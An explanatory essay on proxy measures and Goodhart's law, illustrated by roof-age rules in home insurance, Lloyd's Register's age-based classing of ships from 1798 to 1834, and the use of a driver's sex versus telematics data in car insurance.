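# Proxy problems in classification: cheap measures that replace what matters, in insurance and beyond

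## Proxies, true variables and decision rules

A proxy is a quantity people measure in place of one they care about but cannot easily observe. A home insurer asks how old a roof is because it wants to know whether the roof will leak. A school inspector reads test scores because nobody can directly observe how much pupils have learned. Sorting cases by a proxy saves time and money but produces errors. Some cases are put in the wrong class, and sometimes people improve the proxy without changing what it stands for. Statisticians, economists, lawyers and computer scientists have all written about these errors, often under different names. The best-known name, Goodhart's law, comes from British monetary policy in the 1970s.

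The true variable, T, is the quantity a decision should depend on. The proxy, P, is the measurable stand-in for T. A decision rule turns a measurement into a class, a price or an action, often with a cut-off c, where cases with P above c go into one class and the rest go into the other. Misclassification happens when the rule puts a case in a different class from the one T implies.

The American Academy of Actuaries' *Potential Bias in Marketing and Underwriting Practices in Property and Casualty Insurance* (2026) includes sample guidelines for an invented home insurer. One requires a roof to be in good condition and no more than 30 years old; older roofs and flat roofs need inspection or replacement. Here the true variable T is the roof's condition, the proxy P is its age, and the cut-off c is 30 years. A well-laid 35-year-old roof may be sound, while a badly laid 10-year-old one may leak.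 The age limit is therefore over-inclusive, because it catches some sound roofs, and under-inclusive, because it misses some leaking ones. Lowering the cut-off to 20 years would catch more leaking roofs but also more sound ones, and raising it to 40 would catch fewer of both. As long as the insurer uses age alone, it can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

With the inspection clause, the insurer uses the cheap measure on everybody and pays for the expensive one only where the cheap one suggests trouble, so the owner of a sound old roof can still show that it is sound. A leaking ten-year-old roof is still accepted, because the age rule doesn't require an inspection for it.

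### Why anyone uses a proxy

Measuring T may cost too much. Sending a surveyor to every roof would use up much of the premium. The measurement may also come too late, because an insurer sets its price at the start of the year and learns about the claims afterwards. Or T may be private: drivers know how often they drive home tired and have little reason to tell the insurer. Some quantities can't be observed at all. An insurer most wants to know a house's expected claim cost, the average over all the ways the coming year might go, but in one year it sees only whether the house had a claim. It can estimate that average only by grouping similar houses, and it needs to know some of their features before it can group them.

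The same reasons apply outside insurance. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) lists clicks as a proxy for what users like, pupils' test scores for how well a teacher teaches, and arrests for crime. Its general principle that any metric is only a proxy for what one really cares about is slightly too strong, since an insurer that wants to know what it paid out last year can add it up. But the quantities that decide who gets a policy, a treatment or a place on a programme can seldom be measured so directly.

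Many of the clearest examples come from insurance, so some of its terms are defined here. Underwriting is an insurer's decision whether to accept a risk, in which class and on what terms. A risk class is a group of policyholders whom the insurer expects to cost about the same and therefore treats alike. A rating factor is a characteristic, such as age or postcode, that the insurer uses to set a premium, and a rating plan is the scheme that combines these factors into a price. An application may have to pass the underwriting guidelines before the insurer applies the rating plan, and some applications go to a human underwriter for review. In the Academy's sample guidelines for car insurance, a driver with no at-fault accident in the last three years can get preferred rates, and a driver with at most one in five years can get standard rates. Two equally careful drivers may therefore be in different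 classes because one of them once slid on ice and had an at-fault accident.

Actuaries do not have to explain why a rating factor works. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Approaches to Identify and/or Mitigate Bias in Property and Casualty Insurance* (2023) quotes the US professional standard on risk classification, under which a factor qualifies if costs correlate with it, and the actuary need not establish cause and effect. For pricing alone that is a defensible position. A forecaster can do well with a correlation nobody understands. It gets more awkward when someone tries to lower T by working on P. Suppose that houses with old roofs cost more partly because their owners also neglect the plumbing. A new roof will then move the house into a cheaper class and leave the pipes as they were, and the insurer will have given a discount larger than the saving. (A factor may also carry information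 about a protected trait such as race, which opens the separate problem of proxy discrimination.)

Roof age and accident record are predictor proxies, which a rule uses as inputs. An outcome proxy replaces the result that the rule is built to predict or improve. For instance, an insurer that wants to forecast crashes will usually train its model on claims, but drivers who pay for their own small dents don't file any. The model then learns who files claims, which is similar but not identical to who crashes.

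Thomas and Uminsky retell a medical example that shows how much a proxy can differ from the true variable. In 2017, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer looked for the items in electronic medical records that best predicted a future stroke. Among the strongest predictors were accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy, none of which makes sense as a cause of strokes. The records captured strokes only as billing codes, which a patient acquires only by going to a doctor, getting the tests and receiving the diagnosis. The model was therefore largely identifying people who use a lot of health care.

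An insurer with a poor predictor proxy can find the error by comparing its forecasts with what happened. With a poor outcome proxy, that comparison uses the faulty measure, so the stroke model could pass every accuracy test its builders set and still get strokes wrong. More data of the same sort would not help, so someone has to collect T, at least for a sample.

### How often a proxy sorts wrongly

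How many mistakes should one expect from a decent proxy? An idealised case has an exact answer. Suppose that T and P are jointly normal, which means roughly that each follows the bell curve and that a scatter plot of the two makes an oval cloud. Their correlation r measures how narrow the cloud is: at r = 0 the proxy carries no information, and at r = 1 the points lie on a straight line. If we measure both in standard deviations from their averages, we can write

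T = rP + √(1 − r²) · E,

where E is noise, also bell-shaped and unrelated to P.

Now split the cases at the median twice, once by P and once by T, and ask how often the two splits agree. Plot P along one axis and E along the other. That cloud is round, so the chance of landing in any wedge drawn from the centre is just the wedge's angle divided by a full turn. One line through the centre separates high P from low P, another separates high T from low T, and the two lines cross at an angle of arccos(r). The cases on which the splits disagree fill the two opposite wedges between the lines, and those wedges take up arccos(r)/π of the circle. Everything else agrees, so

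share sorted alike = 1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

| Correlation r | Share sorted alike at the median | Average T among the top tenth by P (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 1.40 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 1.58 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.76 |

A correlation of 0.5, which would please many researchers, sorts only 17 percentage points more cases correctly than a coin toss. A correlation of 0.9 still misplaces one case in seven, and r has to reach about 0.99 to sort 95% of cases correctly. These error rates somewhat overstate the harm, because the mistakes cluster around the cut-off, where cases on either side differ little. How much they overstate it depends on how differently the classes are treated. If one class gets a policy and the other gets none, a small difference in T leads to a large difference in treatment.

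Many rules select an extreme group rather than half the cases, such as the safest tenth of drivers for the best rate. The top tenth of a bell curve lies on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean (the curve's height at the cut-off, 0.1755, divided by 0.1). If a rule selects by P, the noise E averages zero among the selected cases, so their average T is r × 1.755. At r = 0.5 this is 0.88, half their average on P, and only about a third of them are in the top tenth by T. The gap widens with stricter selection. The top hundredth by P averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy and 1.33 on the true variable.

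An insurer need not lose money on this. If it has years of claims records, it can base the premium for its best class of drivers on what those drivers have cost, rather than taking their scores at face value. The class as a whole then pays the right amount, but some people in it still pay for others. In home insurance, for example, the owner of a sound old roof subsidises the owner of a rotten one. So a proxy can be accurate enough on average to keep an insurer solvent and still be wrong about many individuals, who mind being misjudged.

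Real data seldom follow the bell curve exactly. The median figures are fairly robust, because stretching or squeezing either scale leaves everyone on the same side of the median. But the figures for the top tenth depend on the straight-line relation holding far out in the tail, where there are few cases to check it.

The errors come from the noise between P and T. The insurer's guidelines do not change the roofs, and the errors would occur even if nobody cheated and the insurer kept its rule secret.

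### When the rule changes the relationship

So far we have assumed that r is fixed. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985, noticed that r may change when somebody starts to rely on it.

The setting was an attempt to control inflation through the money supply. In *Whither Now?*, a memoir of his career, Goodhart (1997) recalls that in 1970 he and his colleagues estimated a demand-for-money function, an equation linking the money that people hold to their incomes and to interest rates. The link looked quite stable, both for narrow money (M1) and for broad money (£M3), which includes interest-bearing deposits. British banks had been under direct limits on lending more or less continuously since 1939. The Bank concluded that if the demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, it could use those rates to control the money supply and no longer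 needed the limits, which were lifted in 1971.

In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. The equation for £M3, the Bank's preferred measure, had failed within a couple of years of its introduction. Goodhart attributes much of this to the new regime itself. Banks were now free to compete for deposits, and they offered such high interest rates that some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had just borrowed. Such loans raise £M3 without financing any spending. In the terms used above, P rose for reasons that had little to do with T.

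Goodhart turned the experience into a joke at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference and published the papers in 1976, identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first to mention Goodhart's law. The paper is easier to find in its reprint, Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*. The original wording is "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." This is more careful than his 1997 retelling, which restricted the law to governments and dropped "tend to", so that the regularity "will collapse".

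Goodhart has never overstated the evidence for his law. *Goodhart's law* (2018), his own short account, describes the line as a humorous throwaway based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Other factors could also have contributed to the breakdown. The oil shock and the property boom and bust of those years would have disrupted many equations. Central banks had also tended to choose whichever measure of money had shown the steadiest relationship with incomes in the past, and anything chosen for an outstanding record is likely to disappoint later, for the same reason that the top tenth by P disappoints on T. But that kind of selection should only pull the chosen measure back towards the others. Goodhart was struck that in country after country the chosen measure broke down worst, while in Britain the equation for M1 kept working. This suggests that choosing the measure, or something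 that came with that choice, contributed to the breakdown.

However, the memoir also reports that £M3 surged and later fell before inflation did the same. Most British monetarists, who held that the money supply drives prices, concluded that broad money had been the right thing to watch all along. The law's founding case therefore shows that an estimated equation failed under a new regime, but not that the proxy had lost all its information about inflation.

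Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, distinguishes the law from the familiar warning about spurious correlations. The regularities are real, but they depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. For example, the demand for money was stable when banks could not compete freely for deposits. The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is a related but more rigorous idea. When a policy changes, people change their behaviour, so relationships estimated under the old policy are misleading about the new one. Goodhart considers his law a little more general because the authorities also respond. Once they have announced a target, they want to be seen to hit it and may overlook some manipulation that helps them do so.

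The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion from the evaluation of social programmes. Campbell (1979), *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, came out of a seminar in September 1974, ten months before Goodhart's Sydney paper. He argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more the indicator will suffer "corruption pressures", and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell thought that pressure on P could make T itself worse, as well as stop P from tracking T, which was Goodhart's worry.

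Campbell's examples support this, though he admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. Some police departments were under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could raise it by failing to record complaints, which made the rate inaccurate. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to many unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. This distorted justice as well as the rate. In Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to items on the final test. This is pure gaming, which means changing the proxy without changing the true variable in order to get a better classification. Campbell still thought achievement tests were a useful indicator where teachers taught normally and aimed at general competence. He made the same point about Chicago, where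 people trusted the census more than the vote counts, although the census had far fewer safeguards. He thought this was because hardly anything had depended on the census for a long time.

The version that most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not from Goodhart or Campbell. She took the idea from a 1996 essay on accountability by Keith Hoskin. In *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on the audit of British universities, Strathern (1997) wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The "target" here is the proxy that people aim at, not the true variable behind it. Her example was the upper second, a good class of British degree. The more everyone expects to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another. This can happen without any cheating, once nearly everyone clears the cut-off.

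Strathern's sentence is the neatest of the three and the most sweeping, since it leaves out Goodhart's "tend to" and Campbell's "the more". Later writers have tried to restore some of the lost detail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several kinds of failure covered by the name, and *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy, 2023) presents a formal model for machine-learned scores, with uses that include consumer credit and forecasts of insurers' outlays. The detail matters because pressure on a proxy does not always ruin it. A homeowner who wants to pass the 30-year rule can put on a new roof, which changes both P and T, as the insurer would like, or misstate the year of the old one, which changes only P. Which response the rule mostly produces depends on the price of a roof, the odds that anyone will check, and how much the policy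 is worth.

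## Ships classed by age and place of build, 1798 to 1834

At the end of the eighteenth century, London's marine underwriters, who insured ships and their cargoes, set an age limit for ships, much like the one home insurers set for roofs. Critics later blamed the limit for a generation of bad ships, complaining that builders had stopped making new ships to last. Owners could get the best class honestly by buying a new ship, so falsification, the main worry about diagnosis codes in American health insurance, played little part.

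### From surveys to a table of years

In 1760 a group of underwriters at Lloyd's Coffee House in London founded a society to publish a register of ships. Without a register, anyone pricing or choosing a ship had to inspect it or rely on hearsay. The oldest surviving volume, from 1764, lists a grade for each hull of A, E, I, O or U, with A the best, and a separate grade for its equipment of G, M or B, for good, middling or bad. The society later used numbers for equipment, and Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Classification Symbols* dates the combination of letter and number, as in A1, to 1775.

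Both grades came from surveyors who had looked at the ship. According to Probert (1999), in *The Humanitarian, Technical and Political Response to Shipwreck*, many were retired sea captains, and the society hired them as needed and gave them no written rules. Their opinions were therefore a noisy proxy for how likely a ship was to survive its voyages, but it was hard for an owner to get a better opinion from an honest surveyor without improving the ship.

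In the late 1790s the society decided that its surveyors needed definite rules, and it began to class hulls by their age and where they were built. Sources disagree about the year. The University of Oxford's *The "A1" Reputation of the Lloyd's Register of Shipping* and Royal Museums Greenwich's *Lloyd's Register Of Shipping* give 1797, Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Researching the Earliest Registers* gives 1798, and The China Mail's *Lloyd's Register*, a lecture printed in 1921, gives 1799. The first two dates may refer to the same book, since Probert finds the new system in the volume for 1797–98.

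The lecture has the fullest list of how long a ship could stay in the first class.

| Place of build | Years in the first class |
|---|---|
| Thames, royal dockyards, India | 13 |
| Some ports on England's south coast; United States, if of southern live oak | 12 |
| Liverpool, Bristol, some Channel ports; Quebec, Bermuda | 10 |
| Wales, Scotland, north-east England | 8 |
| United States, other timber | 6 |
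| Other colonies; ships of fir | 5, sometimes 4 |

Other accounts are simpler. Lloyd's Register Foundation gives 13 years for ships built on the Thames and eight for those built elsewhere, and Probert gives a range of six to 12 years.

A ship's age and place of build gave some information about its condition, because timber rots and yards differed in their wood and workmanship. They were also harder to dispute than a captain's impression of a hull, which mattered to underwriters who suspected owners of lying about repairs. But the rule ignored how well the yard had built a particular ship. Probert points out that a hull of larch could qualify as easily as one of English oak, although larch lasts less well when wet. Once a ship's term ran out, no repair could win back its A1. Even if the ship was sound, its owner could not appeal to an inspection, as the owner of an old roof can.

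### Why a builder might build worse ships

James Silk Buckingham, the member of Parliament for Sheffield, made the best-known attack on the rule. In 1836 he had chaired a Select Committee on Shipwrecks, which heard 33 witnesses, and had drafted its report. On 9 March 1837 he asked the Commons for leave to bring in a bill to regulate merchant shipping, and Hansard records his argument.

Buckingham argued that merchants always preferred the newest ship because goods carried in the newest ships had the lowest premiums. Once a merchant had insured his goods for their full value, he no longer cared whether they arrived. Builders found that new ships sold better than well-built ones. A weak hull was cheaper to build, and its early wear hardly mattered because an old hull lost its class anyway. Shipowners knew that a ship past its term could not get good freights, so they bought the cheapest hull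 on offer and insured it for its full value too. Buckingham concluded that these motives had ended all competition to build the strongest ship.

Shipowners themselves had made part of this case. Probert quotes an 1884 history of the register, which describes how owners sold each ship when its first term expired and ordered another, until the country had more ships than it could employ. Nunn, in *Marine insurance now and in the future*, attributes the same complaint to the chairman of the shipowners' society. Buyers of these ships had little reason to repair them, because repairs could not restore the class.

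Suppose a yard in Sunderland, on the north-east coast, offers two hulls of the same size. One is of heavy oak, costs £5,500 and will stay sound for 20 years, while the other is of light softwood, costs £4,000 and will stay sound for nine. Both are A1 for eight years, and either ship clears £700 a year in the first class and £100 a year afterwards. After the first eight years, the oak ship has twelve years of second-class work left and the softwood ship has one, so the oak ship earns an extra 11 × £100 = £1,100 over its life. Since it cost £1,500 more, its owner ends up £400 worse off than if he had bought softwood, even before interest. Selling the ship when its class lapses doesn't help, because no sensible buyer will pay more than the remaining years will earn. If surveyors let each hull keep its class for as long as it stayed sound, the extra eleven years would be worth £7,700 and the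 owner would buy oak.

On the Thames, where the term is 13 years, the same yard would do better to build in oak. The softwood ship would be A1 for all nine years of its life and earn £6,300. The oak ship would earn 13 × £700 + 7 × £100 = £9,800, and the £3,500 difference would easily repay the extra £1,500. So a rule based on the assumption that northern ships wore out sooner could have given northern builders a reason to build less durable ships.

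Underwriters also lose money. Suppose 2% of oak ships and 4% of softwood ships sink on each voyage. A class with equal numbers of each loses 3%, and a premium based on past claims will be about right. Once the northern yards have all switched to softwood, the class loses 4% and that premium is too low. Goodhart described this kind of collapse in 1975, and it can happen without anyone being dishonest.

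Economists call this a multitask problem, after a model that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991 in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. An agent divides effort among several tasks, and whoever pays the agent can measure only some of them. In a stripped-down version, a shipyard puts effort t₁ into turning out new hulls and effort t₂ into making them strong. Its cost is

½t₁² + ½t₂² + k·t₁·t₂ − m·t₂.

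Here k measures how far the two tasks compete for the same timber, money and hours, and m is the care that people take without being paid for it, out of pride or because their own money is at risk. The market pays an amount α for each unit of t₁ and nothing for t₂. The yard increases each kind of effort until one more unit costs as much as it earns. For strength, which earns nothing, that point is

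t₂ = m − k·t₁.

Each extra unit of effort on new hulls therefore removes k units of effort on strength. With k = 0.5 and m = 1, raising α from 0.5 to 2 raises t₁ from 0 to 2 and lowers t₂ from 1 to 0. Rewarding newness would do no harm if k were zero, and it would help if k were negative, as it would be if practice at building new hulls also made them stronger.

In the model, the best reward for newness, α, is b₁ − k·b₂, where b₁ is the value the payer places on a unit of newness and b₂ the value of a unit of strength. This leaves out the risk that the agent's pay varies by chance. When strength matters enough, the best α is zero or negative, and the payer does better not to reward newness at all, even though new hulls have some value. The other remedy is to measure strength by sending a surveyor to inspect the ship.

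### Full insurance as a rival explanation

Buckingham's story contains a second cause of weak hulls. An owner who gets back the full value of a sunken ship has little money at risk, so m is small and the hull is weak under any system of classes.

Most of his opponents answered this part of the argument. Charles Poulett Thomson, speaking for the government, thought insurance made owners more careful, because they could not recover the money if the underwriters proved that the ship was unseaworthy or badly equipped. George Frederick Young, who had sat on the 1836 committee, agreed. He also denied Buckingham's claim that its members had been unanimous. Another member, a Mr Robinson, said that underwriters wanted something like proof of a ship's quality before they would insure it at the usual rate. But unseaworthiness must have been hard to prove once a ship had sunk. Sir Edward Codrington,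 an admiral, told the House that he had watched from the beach at Brighton as a ship went down, and that he believed it was sunk on purpose because its owner had insured it heavily. Henry Warburton thought such cases were not very rare, though Sir John Reed had never met with one.

Insurance alone is a poor explanation for a decline that began around 1798, because marine insurance was already old by then. Buckingham himself quoted a statute on it from the reign of Elizabeth I. Policies also typically left part of any loss with the policyholder, 16% at one large company (Kelly, Ó Gráda and Solar, 2021, *Safety at Sea during the Industrial Revolution*).

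The two causes could, however, have made each other worse. Full insurance does limited harm if the premium depends on the hull's condition, because a careless owner then pays more up front. An underwriter who looks only at age loses this check on carelessness. Buckingham proposed a remedy for each cause: a public board to oversee shipping, and a ban on insuring more than three-quarters of a ship's value, though he left the ban out of his bill.

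### Whether more ships sank

Buckingham told the Commons that an average of 557 ships a year had been lost between 1793 and 1829, and that more than a thousand had been "lost, or damaged" in 1829 alone. The two figures are not comparable, because the list he read out for 1829 includes hundreds of ships that ran ashore and later floated off. Without the ships that the list records as saved, the total is about 700.

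The committee's figures, which Probert reproduces, show an average of about 370 British ships stranded or wrecked a year in 1816–18 and 524 in 1833–35. Nobody knows how many voyages were made, so these counts can't be converted into loss rates. They are also incomplete. Kelly and colleagues compared three lists of ships lost in 1834, two compiled by officials for the committee and one modern. Each list contained between 495 and 567 ships, but together they contained 1,006 different ones. Since each list missed about half of these ships, the rise in the committee's figures could be due to better reporting.

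Kelly and colleagues calculated loss rates by dividing the ship losses reported in *Lloyd's List*, a shipping newspaper, by the number of voyages on each route. They also collected peacetime premiums for summer sailings. The figures below are percentages for a single outward voyage.

| Route (port for premium) | Premium, 1783–85 | Premium, 1820–29 | Loss rate, 1784–86 | Loss rate, 1824–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
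| United States (New York) | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| West Indies and Africa (Jamaica) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Iberia and Biscay (Lisbon) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Canada | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Baltic (Riga) | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| North Sea (Hamburg) | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Premiums and losses on the main Atlantic routes to the United States and the West Indies roughly halved over a period when the age rule was in force most of the time. Kelly and colleagues credit copper sheathing, iron braces in place of wooden ones, better charts and more lighthouses. Competition from Hamburg's insurers may explain some of the fall in premiums on the shorter routes, but not why fewer ships sank in the Atlantic.

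The rise in losses on the Baltic route has an explanation unrelated to ships' classes. Merchants had begun sending ships through the ice season, and the share of Baltic ships reaching London between December and May went from 3% in 1789 to over 20% in 1826. On the Canadian route, Kelly and colleagues blame the growth of the timber trade, which used old ships and stacked part of the cargo on deck, so that they capsized easily. This explanation is partly tied to the age rule, which created a supply of cheap ships that had lost their class and that nobody had much reason to repair. Such ships were good enough to carry timber. In the 1837 debate, a Captain Pechell called it notorious that a ship fit for nothing else went to Canada for timber. No source here gives the classes of the timber ships, so the size of this effect is unknown.

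The growth of these dangerous trades also helps to explain why people at the time thought the sea was becoming less safe. On the seven routes for which Kelly and colleagues have figures in both periods, recorded losses rose from 418 to 787. The overall loss per voyage, calculated from their rounded rates, was a little under 1% in both periods. People read about nearly twice as many wrecks, even though the typical Atlantic voyage had become much safer.

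So Buckingham was wrong that merchant ships in general had been deteriorating for a generation, but he could still have been right that they would have improved faster under a better rule. The spread of iron braces gives some support to this milder claim. The East India Company's chief ship designer pioneered them, and the navy adopted them generally in 1805, but in 1818 only 1–2% of merchant ships of 200 tons or more in the register had them. By 1831–32 about 35% did. The multitask model predicts this slow adoption, though cost would also explain it. Owners did eventually pay for braces, even though these still earned no credit in the class. One reason may be that the register listed iron braces and copper sheathing alongside the class, so an underwriter who read the whole entry could take them into account. Premiums also varied with the type of ship and the reputation of its owner and master.

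### The navy and the East India Company

As proof, Buckingham cited the fleets of the navy and the East India Company, which he said insurance had never influenced. He argued that their ships had grown steadily stronger while all others had declined, and that more than 800 merchant ships but no warships had sunk in 1833.

Company ships were safer. In the 1820s their loss rate was 0.6% per voyage. Kelly and colleagues, counting from *Lloyd's List*, put the rate for shipping to Asia at 3.1%, though they apply this figure to all ships in one passage and to non-Company ships in another. But the Company's ships were also larger and carried more men and guns. Most had chronometers by 1790, half a century before ordinary merchant ships did, and the Company's officers had to know how to find their longitude from the moon. Buckingham said in the same speech that the navy examined its officers and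 held an inquiry after every serious accident, and he wanted merchant captains to face similar checks. Any of these differences could have saved ships. The Company was also not wholly outside the insurance market, since London underwriters quoted premiums for voyages in its ships throughout the eighteenth century.

If the age rule was to blame, the gap between Company ships and others should have widened after 1798. Kelly and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. The loss rate for Company ships fell from 1.3% in the 1780s to 0.6% in the 1820s, while the rate for ships on the much shorter route to the United States fell from 2.4% to 1.1%. Ships on the United States route were thus about 1.8 times as likely to be lost as Company ships in both decades. For ships on the West Indies and Africa route, the ratio fell from 2.7 to 2.3. These ratios are imprecise because the routes differ and the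 Company lost few ships, but they show no sign that ordinary shipping fell further behind under the rule.

Even the Company would have looked bad by Buckingham's way of counting wrecks. Probert reports that the Company lost 91 ships in 98 years of the eighteenth century and 33 in the first 18 years of the nineteenth, about twice as many per year, but the later period included a long war.

### The return to inspection

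Shipowners objected to the age rule at once. They formed their own society and in 1799 published the Red Book, a rival to the underwriters' register, the Green Book. *A History of Lloyd's* (Wright and Fayle, 1928) dates the Red Book to 1798. In its preface, the shipowners called the underwriters' new principle "perfectly erroneous" and predicted that it would go far to destroy the country's shipping.

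It is unclear whether the Red Book did any better. Buckingham told the Commons that it followed the old method and considered each ship's age, materials, construction and equipment. The China Mail's lecturer said that the shipowners repeated the error they had denounced and let the place of build decide the class. Buckingham relied at least partly on the owners' statement of April 1799, which shows what they intended at the start, and the lecturer spoke more than a century later. Checking whether old ships in the Red Book kept the first class after good repairs could settle the dispute. If the lecturer was right, even people who understood the fault found age and place of build too convenient to give up.

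Both books lost subscribers between 1800 and 1833, the Green Book falling from 233 to 163 and the Red Book from 125 to 75. In 1826 a committee of merchants, shipowners and underwriters traced the trouble to the lack of a proper system of surveys, which the registers had never been able to afford. In other words, the underwriters had used a cheap proxy because measuring a ship's actual condition cost more than their subscribers would pay. The committee hoped for public money and got none. With both registers close to bankruptcy, the two sides merged them in 1834 as Lloyd's Register of British and Foreign Shipping.

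The new society went back to examining ships. Surveyors now inspected hulls during construction as well as afterwards. Age still counted, because each class lasted a set number of years, but a ship that reached the end of its term could have its class continued or restored if it passed a survey. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *19th century Register Books* adds that every existing ship had to be surveyed again before the society would print its full details, and that from 1839 the society dropped ships nobody had surveyed since 1834.

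In 1835 the society had 60 surveyors for this work, 13 of whom worked for it exclusively. The Oxford study puts the principal surveyor's salary at £500 a year and the average for 13 others at £150 to £200, which was three or four times what a skilled worker earned, presumably to discourage bribes. Surveyors could not own a share in any ship they inspected, and the society often moved them between ports to keep them from growing too close to local builders. These salaries total between £2,450 and £3,100 a year, excluding part-time surveyors. The new register had 721 subscribers in its first year, who would have brought in nearly £2,300 at the standard three guineas. Buckingham estimated the nation's yearly losses at sea at £3 million. If he was even roughly right, the full-time surveyors would have repaid their salaries by preventing a thousandth of those losses. The old registers could not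 collect that saving, because it went to everyone who owned, insured or sailed in a ship, whether or not they subscribed.

Inspection also has a multitask problem. Poulett Thomson warned in 1837 that if a public board had to approve each ship's construction, builders would stop improving their designs once they had their certificates. The society's surveys nonetheless became popular, and the number of certificates it issued rose from 271 in 1837 to 1,206 in 1842. It is hard to say whether ships became safer as a result. The few premiums that Kelly and colleagues found for 1842–44 are lower than those of the 1820s for Jamaica and the East Indies but higher for America and Canada, and quotations for a single destination often vary too widely to show a trend.

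## A driver's sex as a stand-in for driving risk

A driver's claims depend on how far, when, where and how carefully the person drives. Until recently, car insurers found these things too expensive to measure, just as the early ship registers found it too expensive to inspect what mattered. Insurers could ask customers for their yearly mileage, but Ayuso, Guillen and Nielsen (2018) point out in *Improving automobile insurance ratemaking using telematics* that the answers were too imprecise to be of much use. Odometer checks were open to fraud. A driver's sex was on the application form, cost almost nothing to verify and was very hard to game. Young men also had more accidents than young women, so insurers charged them more.

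EU law has barred insurers from basing premiums on a driver's sex since December 2012. By then, recording devices in cars had begun to provide data on what sex had been standing in for. The ban also exposed a problem that did not arise with the ship registers. Removing a proxy from a rating plan does not remove its influence on prices if other rating factors carry the same information.

### What sex was standing in for

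Telematics means recording how someone drives, using a device in the car or a phone app. Ayuso, Guillen and Pérez-Marín (2016), in *Telematics and Gender Discrimination*, used it to study 8,198 drivers under 30 who had bought a pay-as-you-drive policy from a large Spanish insurer in 2009. A GPS unit tracked each car until the end of 2011 at the latest. The men drove an average of 34.0 km a day and the women 28.1 km. The men also drove a larger share of their distance at night (8.4% against 6.1%) and above the speed limit (9.1% against 7.1%).

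Ayuso and her co-authors then estimated how long drivers went before their first at-fault accident. Their first model adjusted for speeding, night driving, urban driving, experience and the age of the car. Men still had their first accident about 11% sooner than women (coefficient −0.118, p = 0.024, so chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap). When the second model added kilometres driven per day, men went about 2% longer than women, a difference that was not statistically significant (coefficient 0.017, p = 0.74).

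In the second model, each extra kilometre a day lowers the logarithm of the waiting time by 0.0231. Men drove 5.9 km a day more, which lowers it by about 0.14, almost exactly the amount by which the coefficient for men moved. So the part of the sex effect that driving style had not explained was mostly an effect of distance. The estimated difference between men and women is still fairly rough, with a 95% margin of error from 8% less waiting time for men to 12% more.

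Sex was a poor guide to how far any one person drove. The averages and spreads in this sample imply a correlation of about 0.16 between sex and daily distance, so sex accounts for 2% or 3% of the variation. If distances followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would drive farther than a randomly chosen man about 41% of the time. An insurer could still profit from using sex as a proxy because, as with roof age, the proxy needs to be right only on average.

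In a companion paper on the same drivers, *Using GPS data to analyze the distance traveled to the first accident*, Ayuso, Guillén and Pérez Marín measured how many kilometres people drove before an accident, instead of how many days passed. They compared a man and a woman with a year's experience, 12-year-old cars and the same driving pattern, with 25% of the distance in towns, 5% above the speed limit and 10% at night. The man could expect to drive 62,200 km before his first at-fault accident and the woman 53,200 km. This does not show that women drive worse. People who drive little tend to have more accidents per kilometre, perhaps because people who drive a lot get more practice and use safer roads. Women can therefore look safer than men to an insurer that charges by the year and riskier to one that charges by the kilometre.

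Most later studies agree that sex explains little once telematics data are included. Ayuso and colleagues (2018) found that, among 25,014 Spanish drivers under 40, men had 18% more at-fault claims than women after allowing for traditional factors such as age, experience and the power of the car. With distance, speeding, night driving and urban driving in the model, the difference was 2% (p = 0.57). These drivers had also bought pay-as-you-drive policies from a leading Spanish insurer in 2009, so the two samples probably overlap.

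Belgian data give more independent support. *Unraveling the predictive power of telematics data in car insurance pricing* (Verbelen, Antonio and Claeskens, 2017) studied young drivers whose devices recorded distance, time of day and type of road, but not speeding or braking. With traditional factors alone, women's expected claims were 16% lower than men's. The researchers then searched every combination of the available variables, and when these included telematics data, the best models did not include sex. The women drove 15,409 km a year on average and the men 18,570 km.

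Two other studies provide little evidence on whether telematics can replace sex as a proxy, because sex predicted little in their data to begin with. Boucher and Pigeon (2024), in *Balancing Risk Assessment and Social Fairness*, used synthetic data modelled on the records of a large Canadian insurer and found no significant effect of sex even before they added telematics. *Cost-sensitive Multi-class AdaBoost for Understanding Driving Behavior with Telematics* (2020) also reports little effect of sex, but notes that the sexes may not have differed in that sample.

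The clearest disagreement comes from a newer Spanish sample. Guillen, Pérez-Marín and Nielsen (2024), in *Pricing weekly motor insurance drivers’ with behavioral and contextual telematics data*, followed 19,214 drivers week by week in 2018 and 2019. Men had about 20% more at-fault claims before the model included distance and 19% more afterwards (p = 0.013). In a model that assumed claims were proportional to distance, the excess fell to 10% and was no longer significant, but that model fitted the data much worse.

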